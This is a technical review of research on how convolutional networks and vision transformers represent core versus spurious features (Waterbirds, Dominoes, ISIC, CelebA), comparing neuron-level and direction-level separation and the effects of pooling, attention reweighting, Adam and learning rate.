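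Chew and Wang also trained a control network on images whose digits carried no information about the label, and its feature maps scored close to 100%. So the measure doesn't show mixing just because an image has two halves, and convolutional filters don't have to respond to pen strokes just because they slide over them. The control also counts against the mechanism proposed by Zhang and colleagues as the main cause here, since that mechanism would make channels respond to the digit even when it is uninformative. The first network's channels seem to respond to the digit because it correlates with the label.

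A simpler measure, the share of a map's total activation that falls in the half over the object, gave similar results without any swapping.

This is consistent with Qiu and colleagues' count of five shared neurons on Dominoes, because counting large decoder weights can miss mixed neurons.

### From channels to predictions

Chew and Wang also applied the core effect percentage to the networks' predictions. As a check, they used Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the image regions that influenced a prediction, and calculated how much of the heatmap fell on the object.

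| Network on Dominoes | Core effect percentage of the prediction | Share of the heatmap on the object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with uninformative digits | 95.6 | 91.0 |
| Standard training | 69.9 | 66.8 |
| Last-layer retraining | 81.6 | 70.0 |
| Last-layer retraining with one extra layer | 83.0 | 82.5 |
| Last-layer retraining plus the final convolution | 85.7 | 79.6 |
| Attention pooling | 95.2 | 95.8 |
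| Attention pooling, retrained to predict the digit | 6.1 | 2.2 |

Even after standard training, the prediction depends 69.9% on the object, compared with roughly 50% for the typical feature map. Last-layer retraining raises the prediction's dependence on the object to 81.6%. The classifier can only add up pooled values, so it must be giving more weight to channels that depend more on the object, or combining channels so that their responses to the digit partly cancel. Both require the pooled values to retain some separation between object and digit.

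But retraining falls well short of the 95.6% the network reached when its digits were uninformative. Chew and Wang attribute the shortfall to pooling. The variant with one extra layer supports their explanation, because that layer can recombine the pooled values freely before they reach the classifier, yet it added little on this measure. The heatmaps are less clear, because the same variant gained 12.5 points on them over plain last-layer retraining.

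### Replacing the average with attention

If pooling is what stands in the way, a network that weights locations unequally should do better. In Deep Attention Reweighting, Chew and Wang freeze the convolutional layers and replace the fixed weight 1/HW in the pooling formula with a weight that depends on the image:

h[j] = Σ a[j, y, x] × A[j, y, x], summed over all y and x.

The new module computes the weights by comparing several learned query vectors with the activation vector at each location. A closer match gives the location more weight, and the weights for each query add up to one. The module does this twice. The first round adapts the queries to the image, and the second uses the adapted queries to collect the features, which are then averaged over the queries. Each round uses several attention heads in parallel, so different heads can attend to different places. The module receives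 no information about position, so it has no direct way to learn to ignore the top half of every Dominoes image and can only distinguish objects from digits by their activations.

Chew and Wang train this module and a new classifier on 1,000 group-balanced images, the same number as for last-layer retraining. The prediction's core effect percentage rises to 95.2%, close to that of the network trained with uninformative digits. When they train the module to predict the digit instead, the percentage falls to 6.1%. The frozen feature maps therefore contain both features in a form that the module can separate.

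### Accuracy on six datasets

Chew and Wang compared the methods on six datasets, each time training a ResNet-18 from random weights. They report minority-group accuracy, the accuracy over all images where the shortcut fails. This can be higher than worst-group accuracy. The shortcut is the background in Spawrious (generated pictures of dogs) and Spuco-Animals (birds and dogs), and the background and a second object in UrbanCars.

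| Dataset | Standard training | Last-layer retraining | Attention pooling | Gain over last-layer retraining | Share of remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5 | 75.6 | 79.0 | 3.4 | 14% |
| Spawrious | 89.2 | 94.6 | 98.6 | 4.0 | 74% |
| Waterbirds | 67.4 | 73.3 | 74.6 | 1.3 | 5% |
| Spuco-Animals | 39.8 | 63.2 | 67.1 | 3.9 | 11% |
| CelebA | 90.8 | 96.2 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 32% |
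| UrbanCars | 73.0 | 87.1 | 89.7 | 2.6 | 20% |

Attention pooling beats last-layer retraining on all six, though each figure is the mean of only three runs. On CelebA, the 1.2-point gain is smaller than the standard deviation of the last-layer figure (1.3). Chew and Wang report the same ordering with a ResNet-50, with pretrained weights, and when the shortcut holds in 90% of images instead of 95%.

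The gain on Waterbirds is small, even though the dataset is supposed to be a model case of a bird and a shortcut in different parts of the image. Three methods that use group labels to train the whole network did at least as well, and the best of them, which concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss, reached 76.7%. The gain on Spuco-Animals was three times as large, although its images have a similar layout, with an animal in front of a background. So the size of the gain doesn't simply follow from how far apart the two features are in the image.

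Poor recognition of the core feature is probably part of the reason. On Dominoes, attention pooling makes the prediction depend almost entirely on the object, but the network still gets 21% of minority images wrong, and those mistakes can't come mainly from the digit. The Waterbirds network was trained from random weights on under 10,000 images, so it may be bad at telling birds apart. If so, making it rely more on the bird would help only a little. Chew and Wang found that both repairs worked better when they first trained the network with a method designed to improve its features.

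### How much pooling explains

Dominoes, with its two separate halves, is the most favourable dataset for this account. It is also the only one on which Chew and Wang measured mixing directly. For the other five, the evidence is the gain in accuracy. Hair colour and gender overlap in a CelebA portrait, so a channel could respond to both at the same location. Other measures also give less uniform results. Le and colleagues found partial separation by neuron on Waterbirds and in skin-lesion classifiers.

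Colored MNIST is the opposite extreme. The digit determines the label and its colour is the shortcut, so the two features occupy the same pixels. Attention pooling did about as well as last-layer retraining on this dataset, as expected if its advantage comes from choosing between locations.

This result is also evidence against a rival explanation, that attention pooling wins because it has more adjustable weights. With 512 channels, its two rounds of attention have about 2.1 million weights, while a ten-class linear classifier has about 5,000. If extra flexibility were enough, it should have helped with coloured digits too. Chew and Wang also ran a direct control on Spuco-Animals, retraining the last convolutional layer along with the classifier. This did only modestly better than last-layer retraining and worse than attention pooling. They describe the control as having substantially more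 trainable weights than attention pooling, but a single 3 × 3 convolution with 512 channels in and out has about 2.4 million, so the two methods are closer to equal in size.

Even with the same number of weights, the attention module is more flexible than a convolution because it multiplies activations by weights that it computes for each image. It also mixes the channels, so its outputs are new combinations of channels rather than better averages of each one. When Chew and Wang simplified the module, for example by using one query or one round of attention, accuracy on Spuco-Animals fell each time. Some of the benefit therefore depends on the module's design and not only on avoiding averaging.

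A core effect percentage of 50% also doesn't explain why a channel responds to both halves. Pooling cannot be the reason, because the whole feature maps already score about 50% before it. Knowing which objects and digits share a channel could help to identify the cause. If channels combine an object with its usual digit, the correlation between them is the likely cause. Accidents of initialisation should instead produce arbitrary pairs that change from one training run to the next. Chew and Wang report how strongly each channel responds to the two halves, but not which objects share a channel with which digits.

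The more similar the channels' mixtures are, the harder it is for a classifier to recover the core feature after pooling. Suppose two pooled neurons are 0.6c + 0.4s and 0.4c + 0.6s, where c is the core feature and s is the spurious one. Three times the first minus twice the second gives exactly c. If the neurons are instead 0.52c + 0.48s and 0.48c + 0.52s, recovering c takes weights of 13 and −12. These weights multiply the variance of any independent noise in the neurons by 313, compared with 13 in the first case. The core feature is still recoverable after averaging in both cases, but a classifier fitted to 1,000 images with a penalty on large weights would probably keep some of the spurious feature instead of using weights like these.

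## The case that the two separate along directions rather than neurons

On the third view, trained networks mix bird and background features in individual neurons but largely separate them along other directions in the same layer, much like c and s in the neurons 0.6c + 0.4s and 0.4c + 0.6s.

### Neurons as one choice of axes

Let z be the penultimate activations for an image and W the classifier's weights. For any invertible matrix M,

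W z = (W M⁻¹)(M z),

so a classifier that reads the new coordinates M z can produce exactly the same scores as one that reads the neurons. The mixed neurons z1 = c + s and z2 = c − s from the earlier example are, up to scale, what someone would measure after turning the axes for c and s by 45 degrees. A linear classifier has no reason to prefer one set of axes to the other. If features line up with neurons, something else in the network or its training must favour those axes. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis.

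ReLU is the clearest candidate for what aligns features with neurons, because it acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons store feature A along the direction (1, 1) and feature B along (1, −1). An input that contains only B produces the activations (1, −1), which ReLU changes to (1, 0). That vector is half of A's direction plus half of B's, so the layer now represents some of A even though the input contained none. If each feature had its own neuron, ReLU would not have changed B's activations. Convolutional networks apply a ReLU after most layers, and global average pooling then treats each channel separately, so any alignment ReLU produces can persist to the penultimate layer.

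ReLU gives neurons a special status among directions, but it doesn't ensure that each neuron encodes only core or only spurious features. In the setting that Zhang and colleagues analysed, ReLU caused neurons to pick up the background. The evidence on whether features generally align with neurons is also divided. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) cites studies that found neurons for single ideas and others that found no alignment, though it describes an emerging consensus that networks have at least some tendency towards alignment.

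### The residual stream and the Adam optimiser

There is less reason to expect features to correspond to individual neurons in a transformer. Each layer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, and later layers read that vector through weight matrices. No ReLU acts on the stream, so rotating it doesn't change the network's output if every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is adjusted to match. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) concludes that there is "little reason to expect features to align with the neuron basis" in the residual stream. The same argument applies to the penultimate neurons of vision transformers, which are the stream's coordinates at the summary token.

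Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested the argument on a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual stream coordinates in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. If features point in arbitrary directions, every coordinate receives a small share of many features, and the coordinates of one activation vector should look like draws from a bell curve. Kurtosis measures how prone a distribution is to extreme values, and a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. The model's kurtosis was far above 3, and in a typical layer 20–60 coordinates took extreme values. When they rotated the same vectors at random, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3. The original axes were therefore special, although nothing in the architecture seemed to require it.

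They then looked for the cause. Replacing the model's normalisation layers with a version that ignores the choice of axes did not remove the extreme values. Rotating the trained weights barely changed the loss, which was evidence against rounding errors in the forward pass as the cause. They also trained a model with a fixed rotation between the stream and the layers' internal computations, and found extreme values in the coordinates the layers computed with but not in the stream's coordinates. By elimination, they provisionally attributed the extreme values to Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. Adam treats weights one at a time, much as ReLU treats neurons one at a time, so its results depend on the axes.

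Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, later trained the same 12-million-parameter language model with each optimiser. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with gradient descent, though gradient descent took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Two 2024 studies are consistent with this result. *From Attention to Activation* largely removed the extreme activations by having Adam do its scaling in a rotated basis, and *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* found that they depended on whether the optimiser worked coordinate by coordinate.

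*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) found the same dependence inside attention heads. The experiment started from copies of a transformer that computed the same function and differed only by a rotation within each head. The copies stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training the weight products that determine the heads' attention differed by 56%.

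So a transformer's neurons can be privileged too, but we can learn little from this evidence about how networks represent birds and backgrounds. An extreme coordinate shows that the axis is special, but the coordinate may still respond to several features. Most of these experiments also used language models.

### Choosing neurons, then rotating them

Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, compared neurons with directions on Waterbirds. They froze three pretrained models and fitted linear classifiers to the outputs. The models were a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet; RegNetY, a convolutional network trained on hashtag-labelled photographs and then on ImageNet; and DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels.

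They began by asking which neurons looked at the bird. For each neuron and image, they used Integrated Gradients, a method that assigns every pixel a share of the responsibility for the neuron's activation. A separate segmentation model marked the bird's pixels. The score for a neuron is

(mean |attribution| over bird pixels) − (mean |attribution| over background pixels),

averaged over the training images. Darbinyan and colleagues call this "spuriousness", which is confusing because a high score means that the neuron focuses on the bird. The neuron spurious score of Le and colleagues runs the other way.

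A neuron can also score high while responding to more than the bird. The score averages over pixels, so if a bird fills 20% of the image, the score is positive whenever more than 20% of the neuron's attribution falls on the bird. And the score isn't normalized by the neuron's total attribution, so a strongly active neuron with a mild preference for birds can outrank a weakly active one that responds only to birds.

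Even so, the ranking was useful. A classifier that used all 2,048 neurons of the ResNet-50 reached a worst-group accuracy of 60.2% and an average accuracy of 83.1%. One that used only the 100 most bird-focused neurons reached 67.7% and 88.0%. Selections of up to about 260 neurons beat the full layer.

Darbinyan and colleagues then applied a random rotation to the layer, recalculated the scores and selected the best coordinates again. With 300 rotated coordinates, worst-group accuracy was 55.8%, lower than with the full layer. The unrotated selection that reached 67.7% was a different size, but rotated selections were also significantly worse than unrotated ones at equal sizes up to 250.

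A rotation changes what each coordinate contains but destroys no information, since a classifier that reads all the rotated coordinates can do whatever the original one did. Each new coordinate blends all 2,048 neurons, with a typical weight of 1/√2,048, or about 0.02, so it tends to respond a little to everything in the picture. If the ResNet's neurons had been an arbitrary set of axes, the selection should have worked about as well after the rotation. The drop shows that the neurons separate bird from background better than random directions do. It also counts against the idea that the classifier improved just because it had fewer inputs, as the rotated selection had fewer inputs too.

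Comparing neurons with random directions is a weak test, though. Neurons that respond only somewhat more strongly to the bird than to the background, or the reverse, would pass it, and another set of axes might still separate the two better.

### Finding better axes with a linear autoencoder

To look for such axes, Darbinyan and colleagues trained a linear autoencoder. Its encoder multiplies z by a matrix to produce three vectors: z_y for the label, z_b for the background and z_n for everything else. Together they have as many coordinates as z, so the encoder has room to re-express the whole layer along new axes. A linear decoder tries to rebuild z from all three. Writing y for the bird label and b for the background, with hats for predictions and reconstructions, the loss is

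L = CE(ŷ, y) + CE(b̂, b) + 10 × ‖ẑ − z‖ + 50 × HSIC(z_y, z_b).

CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The first two terms train z_y to predict the bird and z_b to predict the background, each through its own linear classifier. The third penalises reconstruction errors, so the encoder can't discard information just to reduce the other terms. The last term pushes z_y and z_b towards independence by penalising the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which measures how strongly two sets of numbers depend on each other.

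On skewed data, that last term would push background information into the label part. Let c and s again be +1 or −1, with each value equally common, and suppose that the two agree in 95% of images, which gives them a correlation of 0.9. Suppose also that z_b = s and z_y = c + αs. The covariance between the two parts is then 0.9 + α, so removing it requires α = −0.9, and the label part becomes c − 0.9s, which depends heavily on the background. On group-balanced data, the covariance is just α, so removing it leaves only the bird in z_y. Darbinyan and colleagues therefore trained the autoencoder on an upsampled training set, repeating images until all four groups were the same size. This adds no new pictures, and each of the 56 waterbirds on land has to appear about 60 times to match the number of landbirds on land.

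A classifier fitted to z_y alone reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.7% with the ResNet-50. Keeping only the top 20 principal components of z_y, the directions along which it varies most, raised this to 81.7%. The same step applied to the original layer lowered accuracy to 51.3%, because its largest directions of variation usually included the background. The encoder has to shrink the background directions to build z_y, so the strong variation that remains in z_y comes mostly from the bird.

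Darbinyan and colleagues compare these figures with an "upper bound" of 82.9%, which they obtained by fitting classifiers to part of the test set, where the background is balanced, and testing on the rest. It estimates what a linear classifier can achieve on this layer when the background doesn't help predict the label. It isn't a strict ceiling, since it has a standard deviation of 3.9 points. The ordinary classifier falls 22.7 points below this estimate. Selecting neurons recovers 7.5 of those points, using the label part of the autoencoder recovers 18.5, and using its top 20 components recovers 21.5.

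Some of that gain may have another source. A classifier trained on all three parts of the encoding should perform about as well as one trained on the original layer, yet with the ResNet-50 it did 6 points better. Darbinyan and colleagues suggest that the encoder happened to lose some background information. The autoencoder also learns from group labels and balanced groups, while the ordinary classifier gets neither, and their tables include no ordinary classifier trained on the same upsampled images. The results are therefore evidence that good directions exist, but we can't tell from them how much the autoencoder adds beyond balancing the data.

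### The same test on three models

| Input to the classifier (worst-group accuracy, %) | ResNet-50 | RegNetY | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 60.2 | 83.5 | 88.5 |
| Most bird-focused neurons (number kept) | 67.7 (100) | 88.0 (350) | 88.6 (700) |
| Same selection after a random rotation (number kept) | 55.8 (300) | 85.6 (350) | 89.2 (700) |
| Label part of the autoencoder | 78.7 | 87.4 | 93.5 |
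| Its top 20 principal components | 81.7 | 90.4 | 94.0 |
| Upper bound | 82.9 | 94.1 | 94.6 |

The best result for the neuron view comes from RegNetY, where selecting neurons helped as much as the label part of the autoencoder did. Darbinyan and colleagues conclude that RegNetY's features "were already disentangled". That seems too strong, since selecting neurons still fell 6 points short of the upper bound and the top 20 components did somewhat better.

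DINOv2 provides the best evidence that core and spurious features separate along directions rather than neurons. Selecting neurons never helped. Using 700 neurons, about nine-tenths of the layer, did no better than using all of them, and using only the top 100 lowered worst-group accuracy to 79.8%. Rotation also made little difference. Darbinyan and colleagues infer that the model has no distinctly spurious neurons, and note that its scores vary less from neuron to neuron than the ResNet's. That comparison is shaky because the scores also depend on how large a model's activations are. The label part of the autoencoder, however, recovered 5.0 of the 6.1 points between the ordinary classifier and the upper bound. A linear change of axes therefore separates bird from background well enough for classification, even though the two would seem inseparable if DINOv2's neurons were examined one by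 one.

This matches the argument about ReLU and the residual stream. But DINOv2 differs from the other two models in its architecture, its training data and its use of training without labels, and any of these could explain the result.

The separation is not complete either. In the ResNet-50, keeping only the 20 coordinates of z_y that ranked best on the same attribution score raised worst-group accuracy from 78.7% to 81.0%, so the label part still contained some background. Accuracy also can't rule out an interaction like the product cs in the earlier example.

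### Other datasets and later tests

All of this evidence comes from one dataset and from models that were never trained on it. The frozen networks had learned about birds and water from other photographs, where the two were probably less tightly linked. The experiment therefore shows how general-purpose representations store the features, but not how training on a strong shortcut affects those representations. Chew and Wang's mixed channels, by contrast, came from networks trained from random weights on the skewed data.

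Waterbirds may also be an easy case. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) plotted network representations in two dimensions and found the spurious features more separable in Waterbirds than in CelebA, although such plots can distort distances. For medical images, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (*Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, 2025) prefer directions to neurons because several neurons may respond to the same artefact and one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. They also warn that a network may entangle the colours that indicate a lesion with natural variation in skin tone. Using directions instead of neurons helps only if the layer represents the spurious and core features differently.

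Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, extended the search for directions to CelebA and to text. They fine-tuned each network on the task, then looked for one set of directions for the core feature and another, at right angles to it, for the spurious one. On both image datasets, this worked better than other methods of erasing the spurious feature. On sentence pairs, using the language model BERT, it only matched the best of those methods, and the researchers suspect that fine-tuning had made the two features overlap. Their method assumes that the features are linear and at right angles, so its success supports that assumption but doesn't test it directly.

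Both studies needed group labels to find the directions, which limits their practical use and means that the labels guided the search. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and fitted a linear classifier after either standardisation, which gives each neuron the same variance, or whitening, which gives every direction the same variance and so also removes the correlations between neurons. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over no rescaling and by 23.6 over standardisation, so rescaling individual neurons lowered it by about 10 points.

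The explanation lies in the usual penalty on large weights. If λ_k is the variance along direction k and v_k is the weight on that direction after whitening, then the penalty on the original layer is proportional to

Σ v_k² / λ_k, summed over all directions.

A direction with 25 times the variance therefore needs only 1/25 of the squared weight to have the same effect on the classifier's output. If the background varies more than the bird, the classifier can rely on it with smaller weights, and whitening removes this advantage. This supports the view that the relevant structure lies along directions, but it doesn't show that any direction is free of background. The method also helps only when the shortcut has the larger variance. Whitening also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on sentence pairs.

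The closest later comparison of neurons with directions in a vision transformer is less encouraging. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They switched off either neurons or directions that responded more to one kind of background. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features out of many. On Waterbirds, CLIP started with a worst-group accuracy of 22.4%. Switching off neurons did not change this at any layer, while switching off directions raised it to 24.6% at best, or to 36.6% when they allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4%.

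Directions did better than neurons, but the search covered 49,152 directions and only 768 neurons. Even with the best result, CLIP misclassified most images in its worst group, whereas Darbinyan and colleagues achieved near-complete recovery by training on group labels and fitting a new classifier.

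## Do convolutional networks separate the two better than vision transformers?

Most of the evidence for separate neurons comes from convolutional networks, while the best example of features that separate by direction but not by neuron comes from DINOv2, a vision transformer. Architecture could explain this difference, but the studies also differed in their data, training and measures. Le and colleagues compared the two architectures more directly, applying the same measure to both after the same fine-tuning. They concluded that some neurons in convolutional networks encode only the spurious feature, and that transformers have no clear set of such neurons.

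### Accuracy of the five networks

Le and colleagues fine-tuned every network from ImageNet weights for 100 epochs, using stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001. They used two ResNets, ViT-B/16, ResNeXt (a ResNet variant that splits its filters into parallel groups) and DeiT (a transformer with ViT's basic design but a training recipe meant for smaller datasets).

| Network | Type | Waterbirds, average (%) | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | ISIC, average (%) | ISIC, worst group (%) |
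|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 83 | 46 | 84 | 37 |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 88 | 63 | 83 | 22 |
| ResNeXt | Convolutional | 89 | 70 | 86 | 42 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 87 | 65 | 83 | 16 |
| DeiT | Transformer | 88 | 66 | 83 | 12 |

On Waterbirds, both transformers perform within the range of the three convolutional networks. On ISIC, they do worse than all three. Some of their errors there may come from missing cancers in general, as some of ResNet-18's do. Le and colleagues report accuracy on malignant images without a patch only for ResNet-18, so we can't tell how much of the transformers' deficit the patch causes.

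These accuracies also measure only how much a network relies on the shortcut, not how the network stores it. If a network kept the patch in one neuron with a large weight, it would fail in the worst group even though its features were separated. A network could also spread the patch over every neuron and still do well, provided the classifier's weights cancelled it out.

### The neuron spurious score

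Le and colleagues calculated the neuron spurious score for neurons in ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16. For each neuron and image, they used Grad-CAM to produce a heatmap of the regions that activate the neuron, and set every pixel above a threshold to 1 and the rest to 0. A mask marks the spurious region, which is the colour patch in ISIC and the background in Waterbirds. The neuron's score for the image is the share of pixels set to 1 that fall inside the mask. Its final score is the average over 50 random training images.

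If b[i, j] is the thresholded heatmap of neuron i on image j, and m[j] is the image's mask, then

s[i] = (1/N) × Σ ( Σ b[i, j] × m[j] / Σ b[i, j] ),

where the outer sum runs over the N images and the inner sums run over pixels. If a heatmap highlights 400 pixels and 300 of them lie on the background, the image contributes 0.75. A heatmap that highlights nothing contributes zero.

| Mean neuron spurious score | ResNet-18 | ViT-B/16 |
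|---|---|---|
| ISIC | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Waterbirds | 0.45 | 0.14 |

On ISIC, the scores of ResNet-18's neurons ranged from 0 to 0.8. Le and colleagues call scores above 0.7 high and scores below 0.2 low. The heatmaps of high-scoring neurons stayed on the patch across images, and those of low-scoring neurons stayed on the lesion. For neurons in between, the heatmaps were on the patch in some images and on the lesion in others, so a middling average doesn't mean that a neuron responds equally to both in every image.

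The transformer's heatmaps were more spread out. Its scores range only from about 0.1 to 0.4 in the one histogram shown, which is apparently for ISIC. Le and colleagues suggest that this is because self-attention lets the network draw on the bird and the background, or the lesion and the patch, at the same time.

The evidence for purely spurious neurons in ResNet-18 comes only from ISIC. On Waterbirds, the network's neurons scored roughly between 0.2 and 0.7, so few, if any, would count as high.

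### What a low score can mean

A neuron whose heatmap covers the image evenly gets a score equal to the spurious region's share of the image. That score is low on ISIC, where the colour patch takes up a limited part of the skin photograph, and high on Waterbirds, where the background takes up most of the bird photograph. Evenly spread heatmaps could therefore explain the transformer's 0.23 on ISIC, but they can't explain its 0.14 on Waterbirds.

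Le and colleagues do not make this calculation or report how much of each image the bird fills, but the conclusion holds for a wide range of bird sizes.

| Bird's share of the image | Score of an even heatmap | Share of heatmaps that must be empty to lower the mean to 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 84% |
| 20% | 0.80 | 83% |
| 40% | 0.60 | 77% |

If the heatmaps were spread evenly and none were empty, they could average 0.14 only if the birds filled 86% of the image. That would leave very little background to serve as a shortcut.

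The transformer's neurons may focus on the bird. Taken at face value, a mean of 0.14 puts 86% of the highlighted area on the bird, compared with 55% for ResNet-18. The transformer would then lack spurious neurons because its neurons respond mostly to the core feature, not because they mix core and spurious features. Alternatively, many heatmaps may be empty, as in the last column of the table. Both could also be true. A count of the empty heatmaps would help distinguish the two explanations, but Le and colleagues don't give one.

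The same baseline makes the ResNet-18 result on Waterbirds harder to interpret. If birds fill 20% of the image, an unfocused neuron scores 0.8, which is higher than almost any neuron in the network. The network would therefore seem to have almost no neurons that favour the background, even though it misclassifies 54% of waterbirds on land. Either the classifier gets information about the background from neurons that mainly respond to birds, or the score understates how much the neurons respond to the background.

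In an appendix, Le and colleagues acknowledge that a heatmap shows where in an image a neuron responds but not what it has learned. In their example, a neuron seems to follow the edge of a colour patch. It probably detects the patch, but it scores low because little of the highlighted area lies on the patch. This kind of error lowers scores on ISIC. On Waterbirds, a heatmap along the bird's outline would cover some of both the bird and the background and score somewhere in the middle, so this error wouldn't explain a mean of 0.14 either.

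The ISIC scores also depend on which 50 images were averaged. An image without a patch has an empty mask and adds zero to every neuron's score. Only 41% of the training images have a patch, so even a perfect patch detector would score about 0.41 on a sample from the whole training set. Some neurons in ResNet-18 reached 0.8, so about 40 or more of its 50 images had patches. Le and colleagues don't say whether they scored the transformer on the same images. If they drew its images from the whole training set, its mean of 0.23 would correspond to about 0.56 on images with patches, above the ResNet's 0.40. That would reverse the ISIC result, but the only hint that they sampled this way is that the transformer's histogram ends near 0.4.

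### Grad-CAM on the two architectures

Grad-CAM also measures different things in the two networks. It takes the activations of a chosen layer, weights each channel by its average gradient over all locations, sums the weighted channels and replaces negative totals with zero. In a ResNet, a penultimate neuron is the average of one H×W feature map, so its gradient is 1/HW everywhere on that map and zero on all the others. If Grad-CAM uses the final convolutional layer, the heatmap is therefore the neuron's own feature map, up to scale.

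A transformer neuron is a coordinate of the summary token. It has no feature map of its own, and image patches affect it only through attention. The choice of layer matters more than in a convolutional network, because the patch vectors no longer influence the summary token after the last attention step. Their gradients are zero from that point on, so every heatmap computed there would be empty. Le and colleagues do not state which layer they used.

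Even at an earlier layer, Grad-CAM can lose track of what the network attends to. In a simplified version of the last attention step, the summary token gives patch p the attention weight a[p], and the neuron's value is

z = Σ a[p] × v[p], summed over all patches,

where v[p] = Σ w[k] × A[k, p] is a weighted sum of the patch's activations. With the attention weights held fixed, the gradient for channel k at patch p is a[p] × w[k]. Grad-CAM averages this over patches. The attention weights add up to one, so every channel k ends up with a weight proportional to w[k], and a[p] disappears. The heatmap at patch p is then proportional to v[p], or zero if v[p] is negative.

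Suppose a bird patch and a background patch both have v = 1, but the summary token gives the bird patch 90% of its attention and the background patch 10%. The background then contributes only a tenth of the neuron's value, yet the heatmap is equally bright at both patches.

Grad-CAM can also miss background features that a neuron signals with negative values. A pooled ResNet neuron can't fall below zero, because its feature map comes out of a ReLU. A transformer neuron can, and a classifier can use a strongly negative value just as well as a strongly positive one. If a neuron signals water by dropping to −2, Grad-CAM discards the patches that lower it, so the heatmap is blank over the water and the neuron gets a low spurious score even though it detects the background. Such neurons would help to explain a mean as low as 0.14.

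*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) also cites evidence that some attribution methods produce plausible heatmaps even for networks with random weights, which casts doubt on heatmaps more broadly.

### Different axes in the last layer

Even a perfect heatmap would not show which architecture separates the features better, because the rotation test by Darbinyan and colleagues suggested that features have more reason to line up with single neurons in a ResNet's last layer than in a transformer's. Suppose ViT-B/16 stores the patch along a single direction spread evenly over its 768 neurons. Each neuron then has a weight of only 1/√768, or about 0.036, in that direction, and none would stand out as a patch detector. The lesion could still have an entirely separate direction in the same layer. The lack of clearly spurious neurons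 in a transformer is therefore only weak evidence about whether it stores the features in separate directions.

Le and colleagues also compared the last layers' full activation vectors by plotting the training images with t-SNE, which places images with similar vectors close together in two dimensions. In ResNet-18, the classes were separate, and within each class the images clustered by spurious feature. In ViT-B/16, images with the same spurious feature blended together across classes.

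Yet both networks classified nearly 99% of the training images correctly, so a linear boundary must exist in the transformer's last layer even where the plot shows the classes blended. The classes may look blended because the spurious feature varies much more than the core feature, which would make distances between images depend mostly on the spurious one. The core feature could still have its own direction, as in the cases where whitening helped.

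### The learning rate

The same architecture can end up with quite different neurons depending on its learning rate. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks on Colored MNIST, where 97.5% of the training digits have the usual colour for their class. Digit and colour share the same pixels, so a score based on location wouldn't work. They used a class selectivity index instead:

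CSI = ρ × (π_max − π_rest) / (π_max + π_rest).

Here π_max is the neuron's mean activation for the digit that activates it most, π_rest is its mean activation for the other digits, and ρ is the share of images of the preferred digit that activate it. A neuron that averages 0.9 for threes and 0.3 for other digits, and responds to 80% of threes, scores 0.8 × 0.6/1.2 = 0.4. The same calculation with colours instead of digits gives an index for the shortcut, colour. Barsbey and colleagues calculated both indices on test images whose colours were unrelated to the digits, and called a neuron class-dominant if its digit index was higher than its colour index.

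The paper compares two ResNet-18 networks, trained at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.1. By the end of training, 55.4% of the neurons were class-dominant in one network and 85.9% in the other. The paper doesn't make clear which figure belongs to which learning rate, but 85.9% almost certainly belongs to the higher one. On this dataset, larger learning rates went with higher average class selectivity, which ranged from 0.38 to 0.63, and higher accuracy on the unbiased test set, which ranged from 68% to 92%.

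Changing only the learning rate therefore moved the share of core-leaning neurons by about 30 percentage points. The features did not necessarily become more separate, because a core-leaning neuron can respond to colour almost as strongly as to the digit. Still, neuron scores measured at a single learning rate may not be typical of an architecture.

Neurons can also change roles during training. At the higher learning rate, nearly all the neurons that were class-dominant after about ten training steps remained so, but the colour-dominant ones were much less stable. Barsbey and colleagues point out that this differs from the theory of Qiu and colleagues, in which a subnetwork of spurious neurons forms early and stays spurious.

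Their explanation is that large steps make the network's scores grow quickly, including on examples it gets wrong. Suppose a network relies on colour and favours the label usually paired with that colour by a margin of k. Its loss is log(1 + e^k) on an example whose colour is unusual for its label and log(1 + e^(−k)) on one with the usual colour. If 2.5% of the examples have an unusual colour, they account for about 10% of the total loss at k = 1 and 95% at k = 5. Confident mistakes then dominate the gradient and push the network away from the shortcut.

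*Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* attributes the benefit to an implicit regularisation that gets stronger with larger learning rates and smaller batches, and reports that full-batch gradient descent doesn't have the same effect. If so, batch size complicates comparisons between Le and colleagues' results on Waterbirds and ISIC, because they used batches of 32 images for Waterbirds and 64 for ISIC.

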